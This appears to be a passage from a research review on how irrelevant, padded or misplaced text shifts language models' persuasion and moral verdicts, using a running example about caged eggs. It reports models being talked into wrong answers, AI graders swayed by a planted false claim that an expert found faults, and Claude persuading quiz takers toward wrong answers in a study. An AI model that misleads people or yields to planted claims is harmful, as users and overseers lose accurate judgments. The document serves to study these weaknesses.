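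The filler test also covered only questions with a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues found models easier to persuade on 1,000 opinion claims but did not repeat the filler test on them. If models rely more on surface features when there is no fact to go on, filler could have a larger effect on the question about hens, but nobody has shown this.

They did find a partial defence. Models accepted fewer wrong answers when asked to identify misleading, incorrect or irrelevant statements in the message and explain why these should not affect the answer. This does not necessarily contradict Kemmelmeier's finding that sorting useful from useless information did not protect people from dilution, because the two tests differ. In the model test, the whole message was wrong, so a model could do well by distrusting all of it. The instruction also let models write out an analysis before answering, which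 may have helped regardless of what the instruction said.

### Reasoning that does not fit the conclusion

When Zhao and colleagues replaced Hunyuan's thinking with that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same question, persuasion fell to 32.4%, about 14 points below the version with no thinking. They conclude that flawed or contradictory reasoning actively harms persuasion.

Another explanation is that Gemini may have noted in its thinking, while preparing to argue for the answer that Hunyuan defended, that the answer was false. Qwen would then have received a counter-argument, so it would be reasonable for persuasion to fall.

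Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, used reasoning about a different question as filler. They asked 14 models whether a proposed answer to a question about an image was correct, showing the answer alone or with an explanation. The models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown alone, but only 29.7% of those shown with a plausible explanation.

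An explanation borrowed from another question made all 14 judges more likely to reject answers. They rejected 23.3% of correct answers when there was no explanation and about 54% when there was a mismatched one. So irrelevant reasoning can count against an answer even when it doesn't argue for the other side.

Cai and colleagues also tested filler that had the form of an explanation but contained no information about the image or the answer. It made the judges slightly more inclined to reject answers, shifting their threshold for acceptance by 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12). With a shift of that size, a judge that would otherwise reject 42% of wrong answers would reject about 45%. This small effect was in the opposite direction from the one in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

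The difference in role may explain this. Cai and colleagues asked judges to assess an answer, and a judge may take an empty explanation as a sign that no better one was available. Qwen had to answer the question itself and could go along with the message. The studies also used different models, and only Cai and colleagues' judges could check an answer against an image. Evidence that filler persuades one model therefore doesn't show that it persuades models in general.

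Wrong reasoning had a different effect again when it appeared in the model's own earlier answer, where it made the model less likely to correct that answer. In part of the arithmetic test, Huang planted working with an error in one round, carried the error through to the end, and gave the wrong verdict that followed from it. When the user mildly disputed the answer, Sonnet 4.6 corrected it 29 points less often than when the wrong answer appeared without working (10 to 48). When the user only asked, "Are you sure?", the difference was 41 points. Whether the answer was correct still mattered, since the model corrected 57% of these wrong answers after the mild dispute and abandoned only 6% of correct ones with full working.

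These results suggest that the damage comes more from a mismatch between reasoning and conclusion than from falsehood. The faulty working and Cai and colleagues' plausible explanations were both effective, even though they supported wrong answers. The borrowed explanations backfired because they did not lead to the conclusion.

In the case about hens, this would make the point about white feathers more likely to hurt the argument than filler. A reader might pass over a sentence about careful thought but notice that the hens' colour doesn't support the conclusion. None of these experiments added a weak but valid point to a stronger one, so they don't show whether mentioning the restaurant chains would help the case or hurt it.

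## Experiments that add morally irrelevant details to a dilemma

In the experiments described so far, the added text was part of an argument or an explanation of an answer. Researchers have also added irrelevant details to descriptions of moral cases. The model reads a case with or without the detail and judges the choice described. In the case about hens, for example, the prompt might mention that the shopper had spent the morning untangling her hair, then ask whether she was wrong to buy the eggs.

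These prompts describe a dilemma without arguing for a side, so two of the four rules barely apply. A longer description doesn't make either verdict look better supported, and there is no advocate whose motives the model could question, although it may still assume that the writer mentioned the hair for a reason. Of the other two rules, Bayesian updating predicts no change, while weighted averaging predicts a less definite verdict if the model gives the detail some weight. These experiments can therefore show whether irrelevant material dilutes a model's moral judgment of a case, but not whether it would do so inside an argument. They also add only one detail or story at a time, so they can't show whether the amount of irrelevant material matters.

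### Movement towards the middle

If a detail dilutes a verdict, the verdict should move towards the undecided middle, whatever the detail's emotional tone and whichever side the model started on. A model that calls the egg purchase wrong 90% of the time might fall to 75%, and one that does so 20% of the time might rise to 35%. The people who reset their beliefs to exactly 0.5 in the experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues are an extreme case. If unpleasant details make a model harsher and pleasant ones make it more lenient, the verdict is changing because of their tone rather than dilution.

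Averages over many cases can hide dilution. Suppose a model chooses the first of two actions 90% of the time in one case and 10% of the time in another. If adding an irrelevant detail moves these figures to 70% and 30%, both verdicts become much less definite, but the average is still 50%. *The Illusion of Robustness* makes a similar point about accuracy in its subtitle, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Prediction Flips under Task-Irrelevant Context* (2026).

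Movement towards the middle is also not enough to show dilution, because good reasons for the other side have the same effect. For a shift to count as dilution, the added detail must give no reason at all. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) added morally relevant context to 302 dilemmas, for example by saying that breaking a rule would prevent a greater loss of life. Most of the resulting shifts made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Nearly all of the 22 models had leaned towards keeping it, so relevant reasons moved them towards the middle.

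### A story before the dilemma

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put together 60 morally irrelevant additions, 30 stories and 30 images. Each set had ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant items. The stories came from a database of short personal accounts that people had rated from 1 to 9 for pleasantness. Shaw and colleagues removed accounts of extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from a duty. They also removed stories with a moral lesson or a change of mood, and rewrote the rest in the second person. In a pleasant story, you read the newspaper over breakfast. In a neutral one, you untangle your hair after a party, and in an unpleasant one, a drunk man grabs your sleeve outside a train station.

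The stories were long, at 941 characters on average, and came before cases from three collections:

- MoralChoice has 687 clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. The model chooses one of two actions.
- Norm Bank has everyday situations in the form "Is this action wrong?". Shaw and colleagues used 500 of them, and the model answered "good", "acceptable" or "wrong".
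- The third collection has 250 posts from r/AITA, a forum on Reddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. There are five possible verdicts, including that both sides were to blame and that neither was.

The four main models were Google's Gemma 3 4B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For MoralChoice, Shaw and colleagues took cases in which one action follows a moral rule, such as "do not deceive", and the other breaks it. They read the probability of each answer from the model and computed:

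score = p(follows the rule) ÷ [p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule)]

If a model gives the two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 goes to other text, the score is 0.75. The researchers ran each case with the options in both orders, and the table shows the average scores.

| Model | Cases | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Clear | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
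| Llama 3.2 3B | Clear | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | Clear | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Clear | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Ambiguous | 63.8% | 65.9% | 65.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ambiguous | 56.1% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | Ambiguous | 63.9% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Ambiguous | 70.9% | 71.8% | 71.7% | 70.0% |

Unpleasant stories gave the lowest score in every row. Llama's score fell the most, by 29.7 points in the clear cases. The paper's figure of over 30% for this fall is correct only as a proportion of the starting score. Pleasant stories raised the scores of Gemma and Qwen. GPT-4.1's scores hardly changed, and the only detectable difference from the version with no story was a fall of about one point after unpleasant stories in the clear cases. Images had similar but weaker effects, none larger than about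 2 points.

Tone also affected how the models judged other people. After unpleasant stories, the average probability of "wrong" on Norm Bank rose from 33% to 50% for Gemma and from 12% to 33% for Qwen. For most of these models, the mood of the story affects the verdict. A grim but irrelevant anecdote might therefore raise agreement with a moral argument, while a cheerful one might lower it.

### What neutral stories do

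The neutral stories are the closest test of dilution, because they add length and irrelevant facts with little emotion. On MoralChoice, they had no detectable effect on Gemma or GPT-4.1. They moved Qwen slightly away from 50%, by 0.8 points in clear cases and 3.1 in ambiguous ones. Only Llama moved towards 50%, by 20.5 points in clear cases and 3.8 in ambiguous ones. It also moved towards 50% after pleasant and unpleasant stories, as dilution predicts.

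The averages for clear cases are informative because nearly all the verdicts must have started close to 100%. The small changes in the ambiguous cases are harder to interpret, since an average of 64% could come from many undecided verdicts or from firm verdicts on both sides.

The neutral stories had stranger effects on the other two collections. Without a story, Qwen blamed the narrator of the r/AITA posts with a probability of 48.5% and the other party with 46.6%. After a neutral story, these probabilities were 22.1% and 72.8%. Pleasant and unpleasant stories also shifted blame toward the other party, so neither dilution nor tone explains the change. On Norm Bank, neutral stories raised GPT-4.1's probability of "wrong" from 29.0% to 35.5%, more than pleasant or unpleasant stories did.

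The middle also isn't obvious when there are three possible answers. Neutral stories lowered Qwen's probability of "acceptable" on Norm Bank from 80.6% to 74.0%, which moved its answers closer to an even split but further from "acceptable", the answer between "good" and "wrong". Two options or a numerical scale would be better for testing dilution, because the middle is easy to define.

### Why Llama moved

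Llama's score on MoralChoice may have fallen because the long story made it more likely to choose by letter, not because the story changed how it judged the case. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and a model that always answers "A" scores exactly 50% once the two answer orders are averaged. Choosing by letter more often would therefore lower Llama's score towards 50%. Reporting how often each model chose "A" would show whether this happened.

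On Norm Bank, which has no lettered options, neutral stories left Llama's probability of "wrong" at about 79%, and unpleasant ones raised it to 83%. This doesn't look like dilution, which would have moved the probability toward an even split.

The stories may also have made Llama worse at following instructions. Its probabilities for the five r/AITA verdicts add up to 72% without a story and 66% after a neutral one, presumably because it would often have written something other than a verdict. The other three models' probabilities add up to at least 98% in both conditions. The MoralChoice score would not show this problem, because its formula counts only the two permitted actions.

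Shaw and colleagues also ran the clear cases on smaller models and on base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. After neutral stories, the score of Qwen3 0.6B fell from 80.8% to 71.3%, and that of Qwen3 1.7B fell from 95.7% to 90.4%. The scores of the base versions of Gemma 4B and Qwen3 4B fell by 7.5 and 5.3 points. All four scores also fell after pleasant and unpleasant stories. But the score of the smallest instruction-trained Llama rose by a point, and that of Gemma 1B didn't change. Movement towards the middle therefore seems more common in weaker models, which confusion would explain at least as well as averaging.

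Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context did not help Llama, whose fall after neutral stories went from 20.5 to 23.1 points. By contrast, a similar warning removed dilution in Igou and Bless's experiment with people. The instruction did make Qwen less sensitive to tone, reducing its fall after unpleasant stories from 11.9 to 1.8 points. Letting Qwen reason before answering similarly reduced the fall from 7.4 to 1.2 points in a test on 50 cases.

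### One added sentence

A 941-character story is much longer than most of the cases it precedes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tests smaller changes on 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum. In the kind of edit closest to padding, Gemini 2.5 Flash inserted one irrelevant sentence of at most 20 tokens, such as a remark that the weather was unusually warm. In two other kinds, it removed an inessential sentence or changed a trivial detail. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B then judged who was at fault.

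| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| One irrelevant sentence added | 8.1% |
| One inessential sentence removed | 7.9% |
| One trivial detail changed | 6.9% |
| A cue about blame added, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 9.1% to 12.1% |
| Post rewritten in neutral first person | 21.3% |
| Post rewritten in third person | 27.3% |

Adding a sentence changed verdicts about as often as removing one, so added length does not appear to matter much. Rewriting the post had a far larger effect, but the rewritten versions also had differently worded verdict options, which may explain some of the changes.

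Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effects of the three small edits are largely within the noise, because models' verdicts also vary when they judge the same post again. Across three runs on the unedited posts, the verdicts differed in 8.3% of cases, while the average flip rate for the small edits was 7.5%.

But the first percentage counts any disagreement among three runs, while the second compares one run on the edited post with the majority verdict from three runs on the original. If a model's verdict varies between two options, a new run will differ from the majority one-third to two-thirds as often as three runs will disagree with each other. Repeating the unedited post should therefore change roughly 3% to 5.5% of verdicts, compared with the 7.5% changed by the small edits. The gap is clearer for GPT-4.1, where repetition should change about 1% to 3% and the edits changed 7.3%.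 Small edits probably change some verdicts, though noise could explain all the changes for DeepSeek.

The changes caused by small edits went about equally in both directions, so they didn't make models consistently harsher or more lenient. This doesn't rule out dilution, which could make models less certain without favouring either side. The study has a suitable measure of uncertainty, based on the share p of answers that give each of the five verdicts:

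uncertainty = −(sum of p × log p) ÷ log 5

This measure is 0 if a model always gives the same verdict and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. Across 200 posts with 15 answers each, it averaged 0.043 for GPT-4.1 and 0.157 for DeepSeek. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used it to show that uncertain verdicts are easier to change, but they report it only for unedited posts. A rise after the remark about the weather was added would be evidence of dilution.

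One of the cues about blame comes closer to an argument. When the narrator added a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", models blamed the narrator 1.9 percentage points more often. The sentence supports the narrator's side without giving a reason, so it seems to be a weak point that backfires because of what it suggests about the narrator. But the edit could also replace an expression of doubt or regret. In one post, it removed "I felt bad for blowing up", and models may have reacted to the missing regret.

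### Whether the details were irrelevant

Neither study checked irrelevance as carefully as Tetlock and Boettger, who had separate raters screen every detail. Shaw and colleagues reviewed the stories themselves and acknowledge that moral irrelevance is subjective. The database's raters had judged the stories' mood, not their relevance to any dilemma.

The study's MoralChoice prompt tells the model that something happened to "you" and then asks, "Which of the following would you do?" Someone who has just been grabbed by a drunk man may well be less inclined to help a stranger, so a model could treat the unpleasant story as evidence about what a person would do, without changing its view of what is right. Qwen did this in one case, when its written reasoning suggested that a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. This is less of a problem for Norm Bank, where the model judges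 someone else's action.

Two reviewers read 100 edited versions of the Reddit posts and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict. But one found unintended changes in 19 versions and the other in 8, and they agreed about which ones no more often than chance would predict. The sample covered all eleven kinds of edit, so it may have included only about nine posts with an added sentence. Some of the supposedly inessential details also look relevant. When an edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, at least three of the four models changed their verdicts.

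*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of a case with and without irrelevant information. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed much the same, so these models can usually still find what matters. The study did not measure whether irrelevant information makes them give those features less weight in a verdict.

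### Whether small models stand for larger ones

Three of the four main models in Shaw and colleagues' experiment have only 3 or 4 billion parameters, so Llama's 20-point fall is not a reliable estimate for the much larger models that most people use. GPT-4.1 showed no comparable fall. But larger models can still be affected. The neutral stories did change GPT-4.1's answers on Norm Bank, and small edits to Reddit posts changed between 7.1% and 8.2% of the verdicts from the much larger models that judged them.

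Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic responded less to morally relevant context than their predecessors, while newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek responded more. Their study had no control with irrelevant changes, so a smaller response could mean that a model is less affected by distractions or that it misses morally relevant details.

Researchers have known for years that irrelevant context can mislead models on factual tasks, and it still misleads recent models. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested 38 models on 60 tasks from an economics exam, an irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by about 11 to 14 percentage points. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as models that can't reason. This differs from Qwen's result on the 50 moral cases, perhaps because a misleading passage in an exam looks more relevant than a story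 about brushing one's hair. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) supports this explanation, since irrelevant material lowered accuracy more when it was more similar to the question. A true statement about the colour of hens could therefore weaken a case against caged eggs more than the results with these stories suggest.

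## Where the added material is placed

In the case about hens, the extra sentence about restaurants could come before the core argument, between the hens' suffering and the small saving, or after both. Placement can also mean whose turn in a conversation contains the text, or whether it is in the user's message or in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. A result about one of these choices may not apply to the others.

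### Three orders for one argument

Bayesian updating ends at 0.83 wherever the restaurants appear, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Weighted averaging depends only on sums, so it gives 7.25 in every order.

Order starts to matter if the reader revises a running judgment after each sentence, as Lopes proposed, and always moves the same fraction of the way:

new judgment = old judgment + ½ × (value of the new item − old judgment)

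Suppose the reader starts at 5, and the values are 9 for the hens' suffering, 9 for the small saving, 6 for the restaurants, and 5 for the white feathers.

| Position of the added sentence | Restaurants | White feathers |
|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Before the core argument | 8.13 | 8.00 |
| Between the two reasons | 7.75 | 7.50 |
| After the core argument | 7.00 | 6.50 |

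The restaurants slightly raise agreement when placed at the front, because 6 is above the neutral starting point, but lower it by a full point when placed at the end. The difference would be larger for readers who reset to neutral, as some people did after uninformative clues in the experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues. A reset would erase the core argument's effect only if it came after the argument.

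The last item counts most here because the steps don't shrink. If the reader moved a half, then a third, then a quarter of the way, the result would be the weighted average, 7.25, whatever the order. If the steps shrank faster than that, the first item would count most. Psychologists have found both patterns in people. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) describes Solomon Asch's 1946 experiments, in which people who read a list of someone's traits gave more weight to the early ones.

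Order also matters when readers make inferences about the writer, but which order makes them more suspicious depends on what they expect from writers. A reader might treat the point about restaurants as background when it comes first, but take it as a sign that the writer had nothing better when it comes last. A reader who expects writers to open with their best reason would be more suspicious when the restaurants come first, although the strong reason that follows should remove some of that suspicion.

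### The same facts in two orders

The most detailed recent test of order uses facts rather than moral reasons. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional cases with conflicting information. In a typical case, a trusted record says which cabinet held a binder at 10:00, and reports that arrive later place it in a different cabinet. The model must say which location the evidence better supports for 14:00. Zhang and colleagues put either the record or the reports first, without changing the facts or the times. They then computed:

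order effect = share choosing the reported location when the reports come first − share choosing it when the record comes first

Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B favoured the block they read last, by 41.8 and 26.7 points respectively. Qwen3.5 9B favoured the block it read first by 16.7 points, and InternVL3.5 14B did so by about 38.

Some larger commercial models showed little or no effect. Across the 500 cases, the effect was 0.1 points for GPT-6 Sol and −1.4 for Claude Opus 4.7, though GPT-5.4 favoured the last block by 12.7 points. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) cites an earlier finding that larger models favour later evidence. The Qwen3.5 models fit that finding, but GPT-6 Sol doesn't.

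In these cases, unlike in a padded argument, the two blocks support opposite answers. A model that favours the last block might therefore follow a late counter-argument but be unaffected by a late weak point on the same side.

### Filler just before the question

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether text added immediately before the final question could change the order effect in the three Qwen models. In one version, they added sham text about as long as a full summary of the evidence, with source labels and organisational wording but no new evidence. In another, they added a plain restatement of the relevant facts.

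| Model | Original prompt | Sham text added | Facts restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | +16.7 | +34.9 | +26.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −41.8 | −16.0 | −6.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | −26.7 | −11.7 | −3.3 |

In the two larger models, the sham text alone produced about 73% and 64% of the reduction produced by restating the facts. Without the sham text as a comparison, an experimenter might have credited the whole improvement to the restated facts.

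The signs of the order effects show that the sham text moved all three models towards the block they read first, by 15 to 26 points. This includes the 9B model, which seems to be an exception because its order effect more than doubled. One possible explanation is that the last block benefits from coming right before the question, and the sham text took that position. The experiment can't confirm this, because the sham text was never placed anywhere else.

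Placement complicates the use of filler as a control. Suppose the case about hens ends with the point about the small saving, and the model is then asked whether buying the eggs is wrong. Adding a sentence about careful thought after that point makes the case longer, but it also separates the last reason from the question. A fall in agreement could come from either change. An experimenter could also test the same filler at the front, or keep a fixed closing sentence before the question in every version.

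When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record of the location at 14:00, all three models answered correctly every time, with or without the sham text, so the sham text hadn't made them worse at reading. It affected their answers when they had to weigh conflicting evidence, and a moral question usually has no record that settles it.

### Early and late arguments in a debate

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the position and length of an argument affect how well models judge its strength. Four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, read 19 debates averaging 13 arguments each and ranked the arguments from strongest to weakest. The researchers compared these rankings with a formal score. Every argument starts with the same score, which rises for each argument that supports it and falls for each one that attacks it, with stronger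 supporters and attackers having more influence.

The table gives the rank correlation between the models and the formal score. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Grouping and instructions | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By position, plain request | 0.18 | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| By position, three worked examples | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
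| By position, step-by-step reasoning | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| By position, examples with reasoning | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| By length, plain request | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| By length, three worked examples | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| By length, step-by-step reasoning | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| By length, examples with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The position rows run from the earliest arguments to the latest, and the length rows from the shortest to the longest. Worked examples with reasoning raised the correlation in every quarter. They also reduced the gap between the best and worst length quarters from 0.31 to 0.06. The gap between the best and worst position quarters hardly changed, falling from 0.35 to 0.31, although Sanayei and colleagues describe the position bias as reduced. These numbers are rough because an average debate has only about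 three arguments in each quarter.

The correlations show where models rank arguments less accurately, but not whether they overrate early or late arguments. The formal score also ignores the arguments' content, so an undisputed argument about white feathers could score higher than one about suffering that several people disputed.

A second test is more relevant to padding placed between two reasons. Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the debates into five random orders, kept the record of which arguments attacked or supported which, and gave the debates to Llama 3 70B. With worked examples and reasoning, the correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 in these debates, and from 0.35 to 0.17 in debates from the play *Twelve Angry Men*. They conclude that models rely on the natural flow of a discussion to identify how its arguments relate.

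A sentence added in the middle of an argument could interrupt its flow. The phrase "so small a saving" is easy to follow right after a sentence about the price of eggs, but harder after a remark about feathers. Agreement might then fall because the model lost the connection between the reasons, rather than because of dilution. A relevant but wordy sentence in the same place could lower agreement in a similar way.

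### The middle of a long prompt

Researchers reported in 2024 that models often missed information in the middle of long prompts, an effect known as "lost in the middle". *Lost in the Middle* (2025) links the advantage of early text to the left-to-right processing used by most language models. A model without this constraint recalled items from a list without favouring the beginning. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that left-to-right models inevitably make weak use of the middle, even before training starts.

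The effect is now small in many fully trained models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave eight models 20 documents and a question that only one document could answer, and moved that document through five positions. In English, the difference between the best and worst positions ranged from 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3 1.7B to 2.1 for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Chance alone will usually produce a small gap between the best and worst of five positions, so the smallest differences may not reflect a real effect. Training may therefore remove most of the position bias that the models' design creates.

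A model might be able to repeat the sentence about the hens' suffering perfectly and still give it less weight in the verdict because it came in the middle. When a padded case is only a few sentences long, difficulty finding the core argument is unlikely to explain a change in agreement.

Position also seems to have little effect in some judgment tasks. *AMEL* (2026) used 50-turn conversations about code review in which five turns were biased towards "no" and the rest were balanced. The bias in later answers was −0.36 when those five turns came at the start, −0.39 when they came at the end and −0.38 when they were spread out. These differences were well within what chance would produce. The test used only two small models, and each biased turn was a separate judgment rather than a step in one argument.

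### Order in moral prompts

Studies of moral judgment in language models have mostly tested the order of answers or of competing arguments. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports that reversing the two options in ambiguous dilemmas changed 14.3% of a small Gemma 4 model's verdicts. After the researchers trained the model to produce arguments it judged to be good, the share fell to 6.6%. Its accuracy on a separate test of fables also fell slightly, so the more consistent verdicts were not necessarily better.

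In the same study, order mattered less when one argument was clearly stronger. When the models compared two arguments with nearly equal human ratings, swapping them reversed the small model's preference in 35.1% of cases and the larger model's in 16.6%. When the ratings were very different, these rates fell to 22.7% and 2.6%. A large model comparing the hens' suffering with the restaurants' promises would therefore probably prefer the argument about suffering in either order. This doesn't show that it would agree just as much with a case containing both arguments if their order were swapped.

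Other researchers try to remove the effect of order. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents each pair of moral violations in both orders, and notes that people's moral judgments also shift with the order of scenarios. Triedman and Shmatikov gave nine models human-written arguments on 107 contested issues, some of them ethical, and randomised the order. Randomising keeps order from biasing the averages. It would also let someone check whether the side that argued last won more often, if the order of each prompt was saved.

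### Whose turn holds the text

The added material, such as the restaurants, might be in the user's message or in one of the model's earlier replies. Huang tested filler in the model's earlier replies.

Two studies of contested questions vary the form of the conversation. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) tests moral and political claims in single-turn and multi-turn conversations, and finds that models shift towards the side the arguments support. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* presents arguments either as a dialogue or as one block. Neither study adds weak or irrelevant points to a strong moral argument and varies which speaker makes them.

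The clearest comparison of placement in different turns comes from models that grade the work of other AI systems. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and found faults in it. The sentence changed the verdict most when it was in the system prompt or a final user message. It had roughly half as much effect in the grading model's own turn, partway through the record. However, that placement changed both the speaker and the position, so either could explain the weaker effect.

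Brown and colleagues also found that a note naming a source but making no claim had about the same effect as meaningless text of equal length. In this task, a note's claim that something was wrong mattered more than the presence of a note.

*Position is Power* (2025) supports the idea that models treat system prompts differently from user messages. Across six commercial models, information about a person's demographic group generally led to more biased descriptions when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The study measured social bias, though, and not agreement with an argument. With moral cases, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that changing how the researchers asked for a verdict flipped more verdicts than any other kind of change. It mentions the choice between system and user instructions as one way real products differ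 in how they ask, but these are instructions for judging a case, not padding.

### Testing position and kind together

No published study appears to have varied the kind of padding and its position together, in moral arguments or elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues came close when they moved a repeated conclusion through a block of padding tokens, but they didn't do the same with weak or irrelevant points.

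Zhang and colleagues tested order and repetition separately. When the same messenger repeated a report based on the same evidence, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the reported answer 17 points more often, while GPT-6 Sol chose it 23 points less often. Most of the other models changed by less than 5 points. GPT-6 Sol may treat repetition as a sign that there is no further evidence, but the study didn't test that explanation or whether the effect depends on where the repetition appears.

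*Mixing Matters* (2026) has a suitable design for the missing experiment. It moves one document through ten positions while keeping the question, the other documents and the total length fixed, and it includes one prompt without that document and another with only that document. For the case about hens, the same design would use twelve padded versions (four kinds of padding in three positions), the core argument alone, and the question with no argument.

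Moving a sentence can also change what kind of padding it is. The sentence that repeats the point about pain is no longer redundant if it comes first. The detail about white feathers sounds like background in an opening sentence, but at the end it may look like the writer's final reason. Raters should therefore judge each sentence where it appears in the text given to the model.

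## Evidence from real debates and from models that grade answers

Most of the tests so far used text that researchers wrote or altered. Real debates contain long and short arguments that people wrote to convince each other, and on one online forum readers record which arguments changed their minds.

### Longer replies on ChangeMyView

On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster marks it with a delta. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies for *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3, read each reply separately, played the part of the poster, and said whether the reply had changed their view.

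The models disagreed with the real posters in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But some features predicted success with both the posters and the models. The table shows how four features relate to the odds that a reply changed the poster's or the model's view.

| Feature | Odds ratio for people | Odds ratio for models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
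| Link in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

An odds ratio of 1.46 means that one step up in length multiplies the odds of persuasion by 1.46, if the other features in the analysis stay the same. A reply with a 50% chance of persuading someone has odds of 1, so the longer version would have odds of 1.46, or a 59% chance. For the models, the same step would raise 50% to 58%. The gain is smaller for a reply that will probably fail; with people, a 5% chance would rise to only about 7%. A ratio below 1 means that the feature is associated with less persuasion.

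The paper doesn't specify how many extra words make up one step. A step is probably one standard deviation, the unit in a supplementary analysis, so the ratios can't predict the effect of adding a single sentence.

They also can't show that padding works. Someone with three good objections needs more words than someone with one, and nobody separated the strong points in these replies from the weak ones. The extra reason in the detective debates has the same problem, because it added both length and support. On ChangeMyView, replies that combined reasoning, emotional appeals and claims to credibility did best, succeeding 57% of the time with people and 66% with models. Their extra content may make such replies both longer and more persuasive.

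How the forum records success may also favour long replies. Some short replies start a conversation that later changes the poster's mind, but the study counts those opening replies as failures. In the supplementary analysis, which included 40 features of wording and layout, word count had no significant association with persuasion for people or models. But many of those features, such as sentence and paragraph counts, increase with length and may have absorbed its effect.

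Replies that shared fewer words with the post were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade models. Chen and colleagues conclude that people reward fresh perspectives, while models favour replies that stay close to the topic. If the difference in wording caused this, adding a point about restaurants to a reply to a post about hens might make the reply more persuasive to people and less persuasive to models. But the measure only compares vocabulary, so an irrelevant remark and a strong new objection can both count as new.

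The forum includes many moral questions. GPT-5.1 classified 44.7% of the posts as value claims, and the rest as claims of fact or policy. Value claims include judgments of what is foolish or important as well as what is right or wrong. Agreement between models and people was about equally poor for all three types. This comparison covered only overall verdicts, so length could still matter more for moral claims than for factual ones.

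### Message length and paid persuaders

Length might also help explain why models can be more persuasive than people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people answer ten quiz questions while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. The persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

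Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude was the persuader and 59.9% of the time when a human was. Claude also wrote more, averaging 70 words per question, while human persuaders averaged 14.

The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference an intermediate factor explains. When they considered length alone, Claude's extra words accounted for about 6.5 percentage points, most of its advantage. The p-value was 0.037, but the 95% confidence interval just included zero (−0.02 to 12.20). They then added emotional tone and three kinds of words that express doubt or emphasis. The estimate for length fell to 4.8 points and was no longer significant (−1.4 to 10.9). Only words of extreme certainty, such as "completely", still accounted for a significant part of the advantage, at 1.4 points (0.7 to 2.7).

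Length may still have an effect, because its estimate was larger than the one for certainty, though much less precise. Even a precise estimate would not isolate the effect of padding, since the longer messages probably contained more reasons and the study didn't randomize message length. In a follow-up, DeepSeek V3 wrote more than three times as much as the human persuaders, but its overall success rate was not significantly higher than theirs, which suggests that length alone isn't enough to make a message more persuasive.

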